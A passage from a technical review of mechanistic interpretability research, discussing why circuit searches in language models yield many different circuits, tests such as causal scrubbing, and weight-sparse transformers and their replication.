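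The Dallas example is a modest success of this kind, because the same steps work when California replaces Texas. The lookup itself is still hard to explain. *Fact Finding* could not explain it in terms of neurons, and a transcoder feature that turns "Texas" into "Austin" labels the lookup without showing how Haiku's own weights carry it out. Progress on that step would support the ambitious aim better than more examples of the circuits leading to and from it.

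## When one behaviour yields several different circuits

Wu and Barez searched GPT-2 small for 500-edge circuits behind one sentence and several variants of it, and only 66 edges appeared in every circuit. The model may process each version differently, or the search may pick different edges for reasons that have little to do with the model. Until researchers know which, it is risky to call any one set of edges the mechanism behind a behaviour.

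A circuit is non-unique if another circuit reproduces the behaviour equally well, within some tolerance, but shares few of its edges. Researchers usually measure this overlap by intersection over union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity, which Ou and colleagues used to compare checkpoints. Two circuits of 100 edges with 20 in common have an IoU of 20/180, or 0.11. Even with half their edges in common, they would score only 0.33.

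### Two circuits for Mary and John

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that do the same task with different edges. Their method gives every edge an on/off switch and trains the switches while keeping the model's weights fixed. Training favours small circuits that can do the task on their own and whose removal stops the model from doing it. After finding one circuit, the researchers search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

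For the Mary and John task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the other in every test sentence. The circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either one, an IoU of 4.1%. On eight other tasks, the paired circuits were at least 91% accurate and had IoUs between 5% and 11%. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. The Mary and John overlap is tiny, but it is about double the chance level, because two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges.

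Further searches brought the total to 20 circuits, which had only 11 edges in common. The paper takes this as evidence against a shared core. However, the intersection of many runs shrinks quickly even when the runs mostly agree. An edge that each run includes with 90% probability has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. The 11 edges also do the task with over 90% accuracy by themselves, which suggests that they are a shared core.

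Chen and colleagues reduced these edges to a chain of three, which is 86.7% accurate. It runs from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer, then to head 7 of layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed that head among those that lower the right answer's score, which suggests how the chain might work. No edge in the chain controls where the head attends, so the head probably attends evenly to all the preceding words. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, "John" loses more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice, and the chain would get the right answer by counting names.

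If so, accuracy is too loose a test, since a circuit can pass it without working as the model does. Chen and colleagues found similar evidence when they ran a different pruning method with two goals. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair had an IoU of 0.064. When they had to match all of the model's output probabilities, the lowest IoU was 0.340. The researchers attribute the extra overlap to edges that preserve outputs unrelated to the task. It could also mean that the stricter goal rules out circuits that solve the task in ways the model doesn't.

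Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose four edges add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the right answer's lead over the next most likely answer. The first and last edges together give a lead of 4, and so do the middle two, so these pairs are two working circuits that share no edges. As a network grows, the number of possible subsets grows much faster than the number of edges, and many subsets will have nearly the same total. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that the effects of edges roughly add up. But the intact model in the example uses all four edges to reach a lead of 8, so it has one spread-out mechanism, and each circuit is half of it.

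### Identifiability

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would settle its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this idea to circuits, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found that 85 of its subnetworks computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then found an average of 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity.

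Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. XOR can be computed as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". They tried two algorithms on the same network, using a test that swaps activations between inputs. Both matched perfectly, so the test did not favour either.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which must use the same parts for many tasks. XOR is also an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which leaves little data to contradict a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who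 expects the problem of multiple circuits to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

They also discuss the pragmatic option of accepting several explanations, as long as each one helps predict or control the network. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what an edit will do. But it doesn't help find where a model stores a fact, because two circuits with different edges give two different locations.

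### How much of the disagreement is noise

Even if a model had only one circuit for a task, an imperfect search could return several. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG vary on three simple tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times with replacement and ran the search again each time. The average Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges.

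Some of this variation comes from the model. When the researchers patched every edge in GPT-2 small individually instead of estimating its effect, the effect still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the average. When they used EAP, the simpler gradient estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Selecting the top edges then exaggerates small differences. If a circuit keeps 1,000 edges, a slight change in scores can swap the edge ranked 1,000th for the one ranked 1,001st.

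The circuit found also depends on the method's settings. The Greater-Than task asks for a year later than the one in the prompt. On this task, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama. The versions differed only in how they combined scores across prompts and what they used to replace activations. The circuits shared three edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.086, but both gave the same answer as the full model about 80% of the time.

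Many of the other circuits were much worse. On the Mary and John task, every setting tried on that model gave a circuit that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. When two circuits both match the model poorly, differences between them are not evidence of two mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues say that unstable results don't prove non-identifiability, since small samples and rough approximations also produce them. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings.

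### Consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tested circuits for two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. They used six tasks, including addition, Mary and John, and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they built a circuit from the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of these 1,000 circuits. The table gives their results for EAP-IG.

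| | Attention heads and MLP layers | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of large components were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of neurons were specific but inconsistent. Li and Subramani also tried features from a sparse autoencoder in one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

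The measures partly explain both extremes. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers, so a circuit for one example contains about 23 components. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG selected almost only MLP layers. Any two sets of 23 layers out of 26 must share at least 20, so such circuits overlap heavily whatever the task. The rule has the opposite effect for neurons, because it excludes from the task's circuit even a neuron that appears in 40% of the examples' circuits, four times as often as chance would predict.

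The choice of method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. Component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. When Li and Subramani compared the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task, the similarity was 0.23.

### One task or several

Low consistency could also mean that a model handles different examples of a task in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first checked whether an ordinary circuit search would reveal this. They mixed addition with entity binding, two tasks that Llama 3.1 8B seems to handle by different mechanisms. In entity binding, the model reads what several boxes contain and has to say what is in one of them. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no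 better than a fully ablated model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, but it is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% are in both, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the boxes circuit, and 2% are in neither. A researcher could not tell from its faithfulness scores that it contains two mechanisms.

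Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that changed, for example, the number of people, the grammar or the kind of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Across 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found with questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

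The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. A one-way failure may only mean that the harder variant needs extra steps. The researchers resampled the test prompts to allow for chance, but this doesn't cover variation from the prompts used to find each circuit, so some of the failures could still be noise. Edge overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits were interchangeable, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that failed in both.

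Next, they grouped prompts automatically by which edges had high scores, found a circuit for each group, and compared the results with random groups. Of the seven clearest pairs, the groups' circuits divided neatly between the variants in four pairs, but random groups also showed a division in two pairs. For the other pairs, automatic grouping had no consistent advantage. Splitting the data can therefore create apparent differences by itself.

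Splitting a task can also make it easier. Chen and colleagues found no good circuit for the whole Mary and John task after banning the three-edge chain, but they found some when they separated the sentences by the order of the names. Within each half, the right name always comes in the same place, so a circuit could select it by position without identifying who was giving the drink.

### Telling the explanations apart

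Circuits can therefore differ because the model has redundant mechanisms, because the method is noisy, or because the "task" is really several tasks, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

Noise should shrink with more data and better measurement. Researchers could find circuits from independent sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts, patching the disputed edges exactly instead of estimating their effects. If the IoU between the circuits climbs towards 1 as the sets grow, the disagreement was mostly noise. If it levels off at a low value, they could divide the prompts into groups, find a circuit for each group and test it on the others, with random groups as a control. If the behaviour is several tasks under one name, the circuits should agree within a real group and fail outside it.

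If circuits still differ when the prompts are all of one narrow kind, redundancy becomes more likely, but it must be tested in the full model. Suppose the right answer normally leads by 8, and circuits A and B share no edges. The table shows the lead remaining after edges are removed from the otherwise intact model.

| Explanation | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are redundant mechanisms | 8 | 8 | 0 |
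| A and B are halves of one spread-out mechanism | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The model uses only A, though B works in isolation | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues say their circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backups that take over only after damage. Their removal results don't clearly support this. Removing either of the two Mary and John circuits from the full model reduced its accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. If the two were fully redundant, the model should still have been able to do the task with the one that remained.

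The experiment's design may explain the failure. Each test removed the 96 shared edges, and setting over a thousand edges to zero may have disrupted whatever remained. The search also favoured circuits whose removal broke the task. A cleaner test would remove only the edges that the circuits don't share, replacing their activity with values from another prompt. The second recall paths that Hochman and colleagues found need a similar test.

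### Coarser descriptions

A defender of circuit analysis can reply that we shouldn't expect circuits to agree at the level of edges. Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm for the Mary and John task persisted through training while individual heads joined and left the circuit. Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide a formal framework, causal abstraction, for assessing how faithfully a simpler algorithm describes a network. Two circuits with different edges could then each partially describe the same algorithm, just as the clock and the pizza may count as one method or two, depending on the level of detail.

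Li and Subramani's results only partly support this reply. Moving from neurons to whole components made the circuits agree across examples, but it also made circuits for unrelated tasks agree with each other. A coarse description is informative only if it fails to fit some other task or model. The XOR network poses a further difficulty because the disagreement there extended to the algorithms.

### Causal scrubbing

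Another reply is that most studies use weak tests and that stricter ones would eliminate many of the competing circuits. The best-known strict test comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. It requires a hypothesis about what each part of a circuit computes, which implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a neuron only records whether a noun is plural, its activation for "keys" should work just as well in a sentence about "doctors". The test makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows:

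1. Take a test input and start from the output.
2. For each part that matters according to the hypothesis, choose another input on which that part should have the same value.
3. Repeat this for the parts that feed into it, back to the start of the network.
4. Give every part that supposedly doesn't matter its activation from a random input.
5. Compare the scrubbed network's performance with the original's.

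Suppose a network computes XOR with two neurons. One fires for "*a* without *b*", the other fires for "*b* without *a*", and the network answers "true" if either fires. A researcher wrongly proposes that the first neuron computes "*a* or *b*", the second computes "*a* and *b*", and the network answers "true" when only the first condition holds. Both descriptions give the right answer for every input, so comparing outputs can't show which is correct.

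When we scrub the input *a* = 1, *b* = 0, the wrong hypothesis allows the first neuron's activation to come from (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1), because "*a* or *b*" is true for all three. The neuron fires for only one of them. The second neuron's activation may come from (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0), because "*a* and *b*" is false for all three, and that neuron also fires for only one. The network still outputs "true" if at least one borrowed activation is firing, which has a probability of 1 − (2/3 × 2/3), or 5/9. Averaged over all four inputs, the scrubbed network is right 61% of the time, compared with 100% under the correct hypothesis.

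A false hypothesis can still pass the test, however. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tried the method on artificial graphs whose workings they knew. True hypotheses passed, but so did some false ones, mainly when errors cancelled out. For example, swaps might raise the loss on one prompt from 0.2 to 0.4 and lower it on another from 0.6 to 0.4, leaving the average unchanged. Comparing the losses prompt by prompt would expose this failure. Swapping activations also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since both of the algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried on the XOR network passed a test of that kind.

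Causal scrubbing also takes a lot of computation. It samples separately along every route through the hypothesis, so the number of samples multiplies from level to level. If each part has three important inputs and there are four levels, one test prompt needs 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 samples. Human labour is probably the greater burden. EAP-IG produces a list of edges, and someone would have to work out what thousands of them carry before the test could start.

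### Comparing checkpoints

Many claims about how knowledge forms depend on comparing circuits from different checkpoints. If two searches at the same checkpoint typically give circuits with a similarity of 0.56, then a similarity of 0.56 between checkpoints is no evidence that the model changed. To interpret the similarity between checkpoints, researchers need to measure the similarity between repeated searches at one checkpoint, using the same model, task and circuit size.

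When Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on a second set of biographies, more than 60% of the circuit's edges changed, giving a similarity below 0.25. This is low enough to suggest a real change, although the comparison figure of 0.56 is an average over other tasks and includes larger models. The turnover that Mousavi and colleagues reported is harder to interpret because they used only 16 prompts, and resampling so few could change the circuit a lot.

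The evidence from agreement in Pythia is stronger. Most of pythia-1b's agreement neurons stayed in the set from step 18,000 to the end of training, so the method can return nearly the same neurons from checkpoints far apart. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to have replaced every neuron in seed 3. Yao and colleagues also tracked the declining effect of one fixed head, L15 H7, which avoids the problem of edges moving in and out of a ranked list.

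A search that trains switches can assemble a working circuit from parts that the model doesn't use in that way, which is a known risk of pruning. The search may therefore find a faithful circuit in a checkpoint from before the model starts to rely on it. To test a claim that a circuit has formed, researchers could run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and see how good a circuit it finds. They could also check when removing the circuit's edges begins to worsen the full model's performance.

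A circuit averaged over many prompts can also change even if no single mechanism has. Li and Subramani applied their consistency test to checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B and found that the circuits for different examples of a task shared the most parts within the first 32 billion tokens of training, and fewer later. A task's circuit may therefore look different at a late checkpoint partly because the circuits for its examples have diverged. Tracking each prompt's circuit through training would distinguish this divergence from a change that affects the whole task.

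## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

Researchers found so many competing circuits in dense language models, whose weights are nearly all non-zero. Each neuron in these models can read from and write to the whole residual stream, so researchers looking for circuits have a huge number of connections to choose from. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this problem by training models in which each neuron has only a few connections.

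The argument for training sparse models starts from superposition, the idea that a dense network may be a compressed version of a much larger network in which each neuron has one function and few connections. If so, training the larger, sparser network directly might be easier than untangling the compressed one. A neuron with only a handful of connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of channels (the individual numbers in the residual stream).

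### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are trained like ordinary transformers, except that after each update, the procedure keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 and the procedure kept two, it would keep 0.9 and −0.6. A weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again, but only if a single update makes its absolute value larger than that of one of the kept weights.

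The model starts dense, and the number of non-zero weights allowed falls steadily, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up non-zero. The models also keep only the largest quarter of their activations, a mild form of activation sparsity.

Such a model stores part of what it learns in the positions of its non-zero weights. Specifying one position out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, in addition to the weight's value. This helps explain why a wider network predicted text better with the same number of non-zero weights.

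Gao and colleagues deliberately left one component dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. The table stores which token usually follows which, so the sparse weights don't have to. Anyone can read this knowledge from the table, but it is only of the simplest kind.

### Cutting a model down to a circuit

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the next token should be `.add` for a set and `+=` for a string.

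Each node in these circuits is one of the smallest units in the architecture: a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a residual channel that a layer reads or writes. Each edge is one non-zero weight. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find the smallest circuit for a task, the researchers trained on/off switches, as Chen and colleagues later did in GPT-2 small, but for nodes instead of edges:

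$$\tilde x_i=m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\,\mu_i\qquad\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\mu_i$ is its average over ordinary training text. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if the node stays and 0 if the average replaces it. The loss $\mathcal L$ rises with errors on the task and with the number of nodes kept, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token.

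They chose averages instead of activation patching, which misses anything two paired prompts share. In the task with sets and strings, for example, patching would leave out the nodes that carry the variable's name.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. After an opening such as `print("hello`, it works as follows:

1. The embeddings write opening double quotes and opening single quotes to different residual channels.
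2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it records the type.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal from there.
4. A positive value raises the logit of the closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of the single quote.

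The head looks for quotes whatever the current token is. Gao and colleagues checked this by replacing its query, the signal that determines what it looks for, with a constant. On ordinary training text, this raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other edges could support other behaviours, and some of the nodes have a different meaning outside the task. But 41 edges are few enough for a person to inspect, so someone could conceivably find such a circuit by reading the weights, without first choosing a task.

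### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

In another task, the model has to end a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. In the circuit Gao and colleagues found, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, rather than keeping an actual count, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A flat list with one open bracket in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.05, and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list continues to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should treat it as flat. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should raise the average to 0.10 and make the model treat the list as nested.

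The full model, before pruning, made both mistakes that the researchers had predicted from the circuit. This is the best evidence in the study that a pruned circuit reflects how the model works. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they use a similar average, though they could fail for other reasons.

Gao and colleagues simplified their account of the bracket counter by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two nodes to compensate. Their explanation covers six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. They explained three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

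The third circuit tracks the type of a variable called `current`. At the line `current = set()`, one head copies the variable's name to the token `set()`. When the name appears again, a later head attends to a position carrying that name and copies the type from it. The two heads work together much like those in an induction circuit. Gao and colleagues regard this explanation as partial.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

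Gao and colleagues found that circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. Counting edges partly favours sparse models, because ten channels feeding ten neurons make 100 edges in a dense model and perhaps only a few in a sparse one. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

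Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider, with the same number of non-zero weights, improved both. However, Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. AI processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which scattered non-zero weights don't form. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists unstable training as a further limitation.

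The researchers don't expect to train frontier models this way. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post on the same line of work, says the circuits are so clean that they justify the drawback of having to train a new model.

The 20 tasks can't show whether sparse weights would make a lookup like the one in *Fact Finding* readable, because none of them requires recalling an arbitrary association, such as the one between Angela Merkel and German. Closing a string, for example, requires a rule about Python and some information from the prompt. Even with sparse weights, a table of unrelated facts might still need many neurons per fact.

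### A replication finds unfaithful circuits

In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication using models trained on short English stories. It tested three tasks: matching "he" or "she" to a name, solving a simplified version of the Mary and John task, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The replication counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't come only from how Gao and colleagues measured circuit size.

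The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but several tests suggested that they didn't show what the model was doing.

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher asked for "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, as in "when Leo went home, is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability above 95%. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.
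- **Missing attention.** In the full model, a head important for choosing the pronoun attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word. It still works because the remaining nodes respond only to names.
- **New roles.** One node was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names after pruning. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned circuit.
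- **Different generalisation.** In the simplified Mary and John task, the final pronoun refers to the first of two people. The researcher pruned with sentences that always named a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model didn't use this shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits were almost always wrong on such sentences.

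The last test is the most damaging because all the runs used the same model and settings and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. A single search could have produced a circuit that used the shortcut or one that didn't.

Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the final prediction, may be one source of trouble. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.1 towards the right answer in a stream of size 10. If pruning leaves only one of those nodes in a stream of size 1, its contribution relative to the stream is as large as that of all ten before. A minor node can therefore appear to produce the whole effect. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss after pruning. These circuits generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so the correction doesn't solve the whole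 problem.

### What the critique leaves standing

The replication's author faults the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile. The replication also differed from the original in an important way by setting deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits. The author later thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun.

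Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, which tests the proposed meaning of every part by swapping activations between inputs. They defended replacing deleted activations with averages by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than help it, so the method would be unlikely to make circuits look too small. This argument is reasonable for random deletions, but pruning selects deletions by how well they work, so it can find the rare combinations that help.

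Their test of necessity gives some protection against circuits for nonsense tasks, because the full model doesn't do such a task and so has no behaviour that could depend on the circuit. The test is less useful against nodes that change roles, because such a node could matter in the full model for another reason. Predictions about the full model, like those for the bracket counter, are a better safeguard.

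Another remedy is to avoid removing everything outside the circuit at the same time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains the danger with two nodes that cancel each other. Suppose node A raises a word's logit by 5 and node B lowers it by 5, so together they have no effect. A search can keep A and delete B, which makes the pruned model favour a word that the full model did not.

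A stricter test would keep the proposed circuit intact and remove different combinations of the other nodes, sometimes removing none. With B left in place, the circuit containing only A would lose its advantage. The combinations can be random, or a second optimisation (an adversary) can search for the one that does the most damage. The adversary needs limits, such as using one combination for a whole batch of prompts. Otherwise it could break even a good circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts.

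The replication's author suggests building a better measure of faithfulness into pruning and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. This would be a fairer test of sparse training than either study provided.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove a single weight from an otherwise intact model and try to describe when the removal matters, using text that resembles the full range of the model's training data. They therefore don't need to choose a circuit or pick a task in advance.

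For each weight, they find the positions in a text where removing it changes the model's predictions most. They give those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions as possible descriptions. A function might return "true" when the current token is `import` or `from`, for instance. The researchers then remove the weight everywhere except where the function $f$ is true, and repeat the test with the positions reversed:

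$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}\qquad\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the intact model's loss, and $L_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. $L_f$ is the loss when the weight remains only where $f$ is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ is the loss when it remains only where $f$ is false. The score is the lower of recovery and $1 - \text{inverse}$.

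Suppose the intact model's loss is 2.3400, and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. Keeping the weight only where the description applies gives a loss of 2.3401, which is a recovery of 0.9 of the increase. Keeping it only where the description doesn't apply gives 2.3408, an inverse of 0.2. The score is the lower of the recovery (0.9) and one minus the inverse (0.8), so this description scores 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.75. A description may apply to at most half of all positions, so one that picked positions at random would score no more than about 0.5.

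The researchers tested the sparse Python model from OpenAI, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model. The table gives the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed. In the strictest test, they scored each description on ten more pieces of text and required a reliably high average.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
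| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference version of the study, gives the ranges in the middle column, 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. Under the strictest test, the figures for sparse models fall by about half and those for dense models fall nearly to zero.

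The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The Python model has no dense counterpart here, and code may be easier to describe with rules about tokens. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models, so the ranking seems reliable.

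Some of the gap could still come from measurement. In dense models, removing a single weight rarely makes much difference, and noise can hide a tiny effect. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test. Removing one weight at a time will also miss any weight whose function another weight can take over.

The weights that passed can reveal more than the neuron they feed. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, but some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. Another weight helps stop the model from closing a string too early. Descriptions based only on the current token scored at best −0.98 for this weight, since a quotation mark may open or close a string. When the description could refer to the eight preceding tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

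These descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Most refer to a single token or its neighbours, and the Python functions could not easily express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". If some weights store facts about people, this method would probably classify those weights as uninterpretable.

### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models would be much more useful if they helped explain the dense models that people use. In their first attempt at this, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer.

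A bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder that does the reverse. Training penalizes inaccurate mappings. It also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalizes them when their predictions differ from the dense model's. This pushes the sparse model to match the dense model's computation at each layer, rather than only its final output.

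To test the bridges, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. Switching the sparse channel for quote type from double to single made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. In a second test, changing a channel that distinguishes lines beginning with `while` from those beginning with `return` made the dense model more likely to end the line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

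These results show that the translated directions can control the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes the quote type with the same circuit. A direction can be effective regardless of which circuit produced it. Both models also had only four layers.

### Making a dense model sparse afterwards

An alternative that needs less compute is to remove most of the connections from a finished dense model. The evidence on whether this simplifies circuits is mixed. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that further training can make a language model's attention sparse without raising its loss, and that the resulting model's circuits are orders of magnitude smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found no such benefit from pruning the weights of image-recognition transformers. With normalisation held fixed and accuracy matched, circuits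 in four pruned models included a larger share of all nodes than those in the dense model, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Bushnaq and colleagues leave the dense model as it is and divide its weights into simpler parts. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}$$

Each term reads one direction in the layer's input, $V_c$, and writes one direction in its output, $U_c$. ROME edits a fact by adding a single matrix of this form, while this method is meant to break the whole existing matrix into such terms. There can be more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.

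A second network gives each piece an estimated importance from 0 to 1 at each position in a text. During training, random and adversarial ablations weaken the pieces in many combinations, but never below their estimated importance. The loss penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions, and other terms favour using few pieces at a time. The method thus finds its pieces partly by applying the stricter test proposed for pruned circuits.

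The researchers applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average position needed 205 of them. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces present, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the pieces rated as important, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training.

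The decomposition was only moderately robust. After searching for a harmful combination for 20 steps, the adversary could shift the model's predictions by 0.83 nats. After 160 steps, it could shift them by 25 nats, which effectively destroyed them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable but acknowledge that the decomposition clearly fails at 160 steps.

This approach bears more directly on how models store knowledge than most circuit methods do, because its units are parts of the model's weights. The researchers rewrote some of the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. But they left out the embedding matrices, and their case studies concern pronouns and closing brackets, so they have not yet identified the pieces that hold a particular fact.

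### Sparse factors from a finished model

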